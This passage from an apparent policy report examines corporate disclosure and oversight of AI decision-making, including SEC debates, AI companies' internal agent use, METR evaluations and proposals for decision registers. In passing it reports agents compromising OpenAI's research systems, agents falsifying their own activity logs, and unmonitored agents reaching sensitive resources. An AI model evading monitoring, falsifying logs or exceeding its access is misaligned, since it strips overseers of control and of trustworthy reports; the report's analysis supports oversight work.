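Under the draft quoted by Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, companies would report how they use AI in any case, but its effects only if these were material. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the adopted version, under which companies would report either only if it were material. The picker's employer might have had to mention its software under the draft, but probably would not under the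 adopted version. If 8% of its 412 dismissals were wrong, 33 people would have lost their jobs by mistake. Putting those mistakes right at $50,000 each would cost about $1.65 million, less than 1% of a $200 million profit, so investors could reasonably ignore them.

The committee cited figures for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Of these companies, 60% view AI as a material risk, 40% provide AI disclosures and 15% disclose board oversight of AI. Taken literally, the figures mean that at least a fifth of the companies see a material risk and disclose nothing about AI. That would be surprising, so the figures may come from different counts. The 15% doesn't measure how many boards oversee AI, because some boards do so without disclosing it, and others that disclose oversight might only have added "AI" to the audit committee's list of duties.

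The SEC's chairman rejected the approach in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (Atkins, 2025), arguing that existing rules were enough and warning against special requirements for every "new thing". The Commission had not adopted the recommendation by the end of October 2026. It does police false statements, and in 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, reports that the agency is now examining what AI companies tell investors.

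Bramwell (2026) reports in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term* that President Trump said in November 2026 that the SEC plans to require the term "super intelligence". Requiring the term would not help a shareholder find out whether software decides which workers to dismiss.

### Shareholders who ask

Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, proposed that Apple and Netflix report on how they use AI in their operations. Both proposals failed, but they won about 37.5% of votes at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix, which is high for proposals that management opposes.

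In 2026 the campaign group United for Respect asked Walmart to disclose how it assesses the effects of AI on jobs, pay, training and promotion. Shareholders rejected the proposal, The American Bazaar reports. The Walton family owns nearly half of Walmart, so a proposal it opposes has almost no chance of passing. Even if the proposal had passed, Walmart could have reported on AI's effects on its workforce without disclosing who makes individual decisions.

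Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) counted more than nine proposals about AI for the first time. Those that linked AI to accountability, transparency and long-term risk received the most support. But shareholder proposals of all kinds are becoming rarer. *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* (McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues, 2026) counted 334 that went to a vote in the season to June 2026, down from 627 two seasons earlier. The SEC has also withdrawn almost entirely from the process, according to the CHRO Association's *SEC's proxy overhaul comes in waves* (2026).

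### Should disclosure to investors be mandatory?

Opponents of requiring companies to describe their AI oversight have good arguments. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, complains that companies already publish much information that a reasonable investor would not consider important. The new duty could easily add to it. Many companies might write that a committee oversees AI and that humans remain involved, and lawyers would copy the sentence from year to year. Hester Peirce, another SEC commissioner, questioned whether companies that use AI differently should have to report on it in the same way.

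Firms also worry about disclosing secrets. Publishing the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that managers reject, would reveal little about how the software works. But rivals could learn something from the thresholds, and lawyers for dismissed workers would examine the disclosures closely. A company that had to publish its override rate might tell managers to reject one recommendation in ten to improve it, which would make the rate useless.

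These objections are strong against publishing such details for investors, who mostly don't need them, but much weaker against giving them to directors in confidence. Competitors don't see board papers, and directors can send a paper back if it contains only standard phrases. Materiality is also a poor test of what to tell a board, because the board is responsible for the company's conduct as well as its share price.

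### One page for the board

Directors can request a report on delegated decisions without waiting for a new law. Internal audit should write it, because otherwise the operations director would be reporting on a threshold he or she had set. Most of the figures can come from decision records, and the rest from the planted errors and rechecked files described earlier.

Directors who read the report and act on it have a good defence. Some lawyers may advise against the report because directors who have seen red flags can no longer plead ignorance, but *Marchand* shows that a board with no information about an important risk also risks liability.

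Here is a specimen for the hypothetical warehouse company, covering October to December.

| Decision | What the software does | Number | Changed by a human | Responsible executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal for low productivity | Recommends; a manager signs | 104 | 1 (1.0%) | Operations director |
| Weekly shifts | Decides unless a manager objects | 260,000 | 3,900 (1.5%) | Operations director |
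| Rejection of job applicants | Decides and acts | 2,600 | None; nobody reviews them | Head of human resources |

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How long did managers spend on each recommended dismissal? | Half took less than 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| Did they notice planted errors? | 6 out of 50 |
| How many of the 103 dismissals were wrong? | 4 of the 50 that we rechecked, so about 8 in total, and probably between 4 and 16 |
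| What happened on appeal? | 9 workers appealed and 3 got their jobs back, 2 of them because of broken scanners |
| Did any system gain authority? | Yes. Since a vendor's update on 1 November, the shift software no longer waits for a manager's approval. Nobody here approved the change. |
| Did anyone change a rule? | No. The dismissal threshold is still 80 items per hour, which the operations director set in March. |
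| What must the board decide? | Whether to suspend dismissals from the list until managers catch most planted errors, and who may approve changes like the one on 1 November |

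## What do AI companies disclose about their own internal use?

Companies that build AI have given it more of their own work than most employers have, and they publish more about how they use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, report how much work their staff give to AI agents and how dangerous they think those agents are. They publish much less about which decisions the agents make.

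### Research tasks that agents finish

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without any help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

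OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, compares the agents' working time with that of people. In mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work, or nearly 25 hours, for every day of human work. A researcher who spent one hour a day checking the agents' work would have about two and a half minutes for each hour of it.

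These figures measure the work agents do, not how much authority they have. Suppose an agent monitoring a training run notices a fault. It might report the fault to a researcher or stop the run itself. OpenAI could count either as a completed task, but the agent makes a decision only in the second case.

OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because a decision takes little text to state. An agent can write 5,000 lines of code for an experiment that a person chose, and use one line to recommend which of two experiments to cancel.

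More than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, which is better evidence of human involvement. But an intervention could be a change of research direction or a reminder about where to save a file. OpenAI also used an AI agent to judge which tasks had succeeded, so the success rates depend partly on that agent's accuracy.

### Anthropic's risk reports

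Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of whether its models could cause catastrophic harm, and the August 2026 edition includes some facts about internal use. Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merges into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company believed AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

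Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) adds that the company had an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared stronger than its best product and that it did not plan to release. An AI company can therefore use a model internally without ever releasing it to customers.

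Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's controls on its internal use of AI, including a review before a model is deployed internally, monitoring of agents' past actions, code review and software that blocks some actions. The report also discloses a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. This disclosure is more useful to an outsider than a usage total because it identifies work that nobody was monitoring.

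In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version alone therefore probably got too favourable a picture.

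Both the risk report and METR's review concern the risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic could correctly judge that risk to be low even if an AI agent chose most of the company's experiments or ranked its researchers for promotion.

### Which decisions may an agent make alone?

One sentence in OpenAI's September report comes closest to an answer. According to the report, people at the company still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". This reserves the largest decisions for humans, but they could still approve an agent's recommendation without scrutinizing it.

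*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. The list contains the statement that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The percentage doesn't show which tasks these are or whether a person has to approve the result.

Neither company appears to have published a list of the decisions its agents may take without approval. Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Market, at least named some orders and schedule changes that no human had approved. A list for an AI company could be as short as this hypothetical one:

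| Decision | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Restart a training run that has crashed | Do it and log it |
| Cancel someone's experiment to free up computers | Recommend it; the experiment's owner decides |
| Change the software that monitors agents | Nothing, unless two people approve |
| Choose staff for promotion or dismissal | Supply data only |

The list would reveal almost nothing about how the company trains its models. Attackers might search it for actions that nobody reviews, so the company could publish broad categories and give the details to a regulator.

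### What regulators receive

Three sets of rules require or ask AI developers to tell regulators about serious risks. None of them is mainly about who makes decisions.

| Rule | What the regulator receives | Would it reveal that an AI made a management or research decision? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | Only if the decision was part of such a risk or incident |
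| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Similar information, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Only in the same circumstances |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which is voluntary | A safety framework, a report on each of the most capable models and reports of serious incidents | Probably not, though the company must say who is responsible for managing the risks |

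SB 53 deals with internal use most directly. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The companies must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the public does not see the summaries.

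Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state might therefore learn that an agent had secretly disabled a monitor, but it probably wouldn't learn that a company had let an agent choose the company's next research project, because the agent had permission.

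The published frameworks may also contain little information. Calvin complained that Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

The EU code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, has a different gap. The main report on a model is due when the company puts the model on the European market, so a model that stays inside the company, as Anthropic planned for Model 2, might never get one.

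Ordinary employment law applies to AI companies. If one relied primarily on software to dismiss someone in California after July 2027, SB 947 would require a notice. No similar rule covers an AI agent's decision to start an experiment, even one that leads to a much more dangerous model.

### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) suggests a way to fill this gap. It argues that organisations give control away to AI rather than having it taken from them, and that they do so one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to object.

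By their definition, specific people or institutions have control if they can notice a serious problem, dispute the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action while this can still change the outcome. They must also be accountable if they fail to use this power. A working off-switch therefore provides control only if somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to press it. The warehouse manager who spent two minutes on the picker's file had the authority to stop the picker's dismissal, but by this definition he did not have control over it.

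Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who in the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is responsible for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens if AI develops new AI too quickly for people to check the results?

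An acceptable answer names a person, gives a date and a number that others can measure, and describes a way to stop the system that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. An organisation that has never stopped anything can also say so.

OpenAI's September report comes fairly close to this standard. The company reports that it shut down a service used for training on 20 July, after agents had compromised its research systems, and paused one type of training for its newest models for two weeks. It also reports that after later restrictions, the computing power allocated to one class of models fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the difference. However, OpenAI writes that "we" paused and names no one, so an outsider can't tell who could have refused or who would have been responsible for carrying on.

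### A named person and an expiry date

The paper mainly proposes that organisations keep a record, with a named person, for every consequential decision. The organisation would write most of the record before acting, stating who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Afterwards, the organisation would add what happened.

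These records would cover the decision to release a model and the earlier decisions that can make release almost inevitable, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. The public would see a summary with the name of the person who decided. An outside supervisor would see everything, including who had objected, so that junior staff could object without being named publicly.

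Employers that use AI but don't develop it would keep similar records and track how often people override the AI's decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number that someone stopped. Both numbers would be zero for the picker's dismissal, because nobody argued his side before the manager signed it.

AI agents need an extra record because they go on following an instruction after the person who gave it has moved to another job. In a survey that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite, 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. They warn that the figure is rough, since a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. Their answer is a register of agents. For the agent that sends the warehouse's dismissal letters, the entry might look like this:

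| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Helen Marsh, shift manager |
| Purpose | Send dismissal letters that a manager has approved |
| Permissions | Read approved letters; send one letter per approval |
| Expires | 31 January 2027, unless Marsh renews it |

If Marsh leaves in December, the agent stops at the end of January unless a new owner wants it. The register complements a technical audit trail, which would record each letter but not why the company still wanted them sent. A separate system must log what the agent does, because in July agents in OpenAI's evaluations falsified their own activity logs.

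### Time to build and time to check

To answer the third question, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two lengths of time for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team defined in advance.

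Suppose a company takes b days to build each generation, starts the next one immediately, and has one team that takes c days to check each in turn. If c is larger than b, the review of generation n ends

c + (n − 1)(c − b)

days after that model is ready. With 120 days to build and 150 to check, the first review ends after 150 days and the fourth after 240. By the end of the fourth review, the company has finished two newer generations.

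A second review team could clear this backlog, so a slow check does not prove that the company has lost control. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't treat any ratio between the clocks as a safety limit, and are more concerned with "review debt", the problems still unresolved when the company moves on to the next generation. Each company would therefore also publish in advance what it must finish checking before the next step.

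OpenAI's July incident shows why this delay matters. Its engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit two months later.

Companies could manipulate the first clock by starting it late and the second by choosing an easy review. The paper proposes that an outside supervisor keep both clocks, but until there is one, companies would keep them themselves.

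### Would publication be enough?

Rosenbacke and colleagues at first ask companies only for publication, because a company can do it alone without slowing its research. They don't think it would be enough, because a record gives only answerability, meaning that someone has to explain the decision. In their view, accountability also requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a penalty.

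They also predict that most AI companies will publish well-written disclosures that nobody can check, and that investors will then treat the problem as solved. The record of New York City's law on hiring software supports this pessimism. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law applied to them, and few published an audit.

Publication could still help, because if a company says who can stop a training run, a journalist or employee can find out whether that person really has the power.

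More ambitiously, Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that customers, insurers and investors will prefer companies that can answer the questions. This seems optimistic, because many customers will probably buy the best or cheapest model anyway. They concede that without such pressure the first company to publish would bear the burden and gain nothing. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. The paper's longer-term plan is a contract that lets an outsider stop certain actions, followed by a law.

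### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

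Evaluators can examine evidence that Anthropic keeps secret and publish their conclusions. The argument for this arrangement is that Anthropic can't publish everything it knows, because some of it would help criminals or competitors.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

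Readers can't check most of what AI companies disclose about their internal use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Accountants can audit a company's confidential books because they have agreed methods for doing so. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to rely on private audits for AI, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of it.

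Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees. But it has also contradicted Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, though it finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

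That suggests METR can speak independently, but it still can't stop a company from acting. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund, giving them a fixed route for raising concerns, and letting them block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run.

Evaluators embedded in AI companies are well placed to find out whether people or AI agents make decisions there, although this has not been their main subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk of misalignment in agents used inside the companies. The same evaluators could review 100 research decisions, count how often a person changed what an agent had proposed, and publish that number without revealing any experiment.

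### Amodei's outline and Sacks's objections

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

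The waiting period would regulate internal use directly. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know which model had done which research task, so companies would have to keep records that current law does not clearly require. Anthropic is trying a voluntary version, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A fixed period is easy to check, but it may not match the time a review needs. For example, a 90-day wait would end too soon if the review took 150 days. The published completion rule in "Who Can Say No?" would avoid this problem, but companies could argue about whether a review was complete.

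David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable because a company as large as Anthropic can afford audits and resident evaluators much more easily than a new competitor can. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own proposals.

Sacks had already said in September that developers are responsible for making their technology safe, and called the fears about AI "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Companies could then build what they liked but would pay for the harm their products caused.

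Liability would not remove the need for disclosure, because an injured person's lawyers would want to know what the company knew and who decided to continue. Liability also fits internal use poorly, since a model that a company never sells may not count as a product. Sacks's objection is strongest against giving the government power to block training, and much weaker against requiring companies to list the decisions their agents may make alone. Such a list would cost little and would not keep any competitor out of the market.

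### Who may talk to the evaluators?

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

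The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The public accounts don't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control how staff share sensitive information, even with an evaluator it trusts. But if employees can lose their jobs for misjudging what they may share, they will probably share less, and evaluators will mainly see what managers choose to show them.

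SB 53's whistleblower protection may not help in such a case. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain serious dangers or breaches of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to act. It does not cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. AI companies could address this in their contracts with evaluators by specifying what staff may discuss without permission and letting the evaluator publicly disclose that a company had restricted those conversations.
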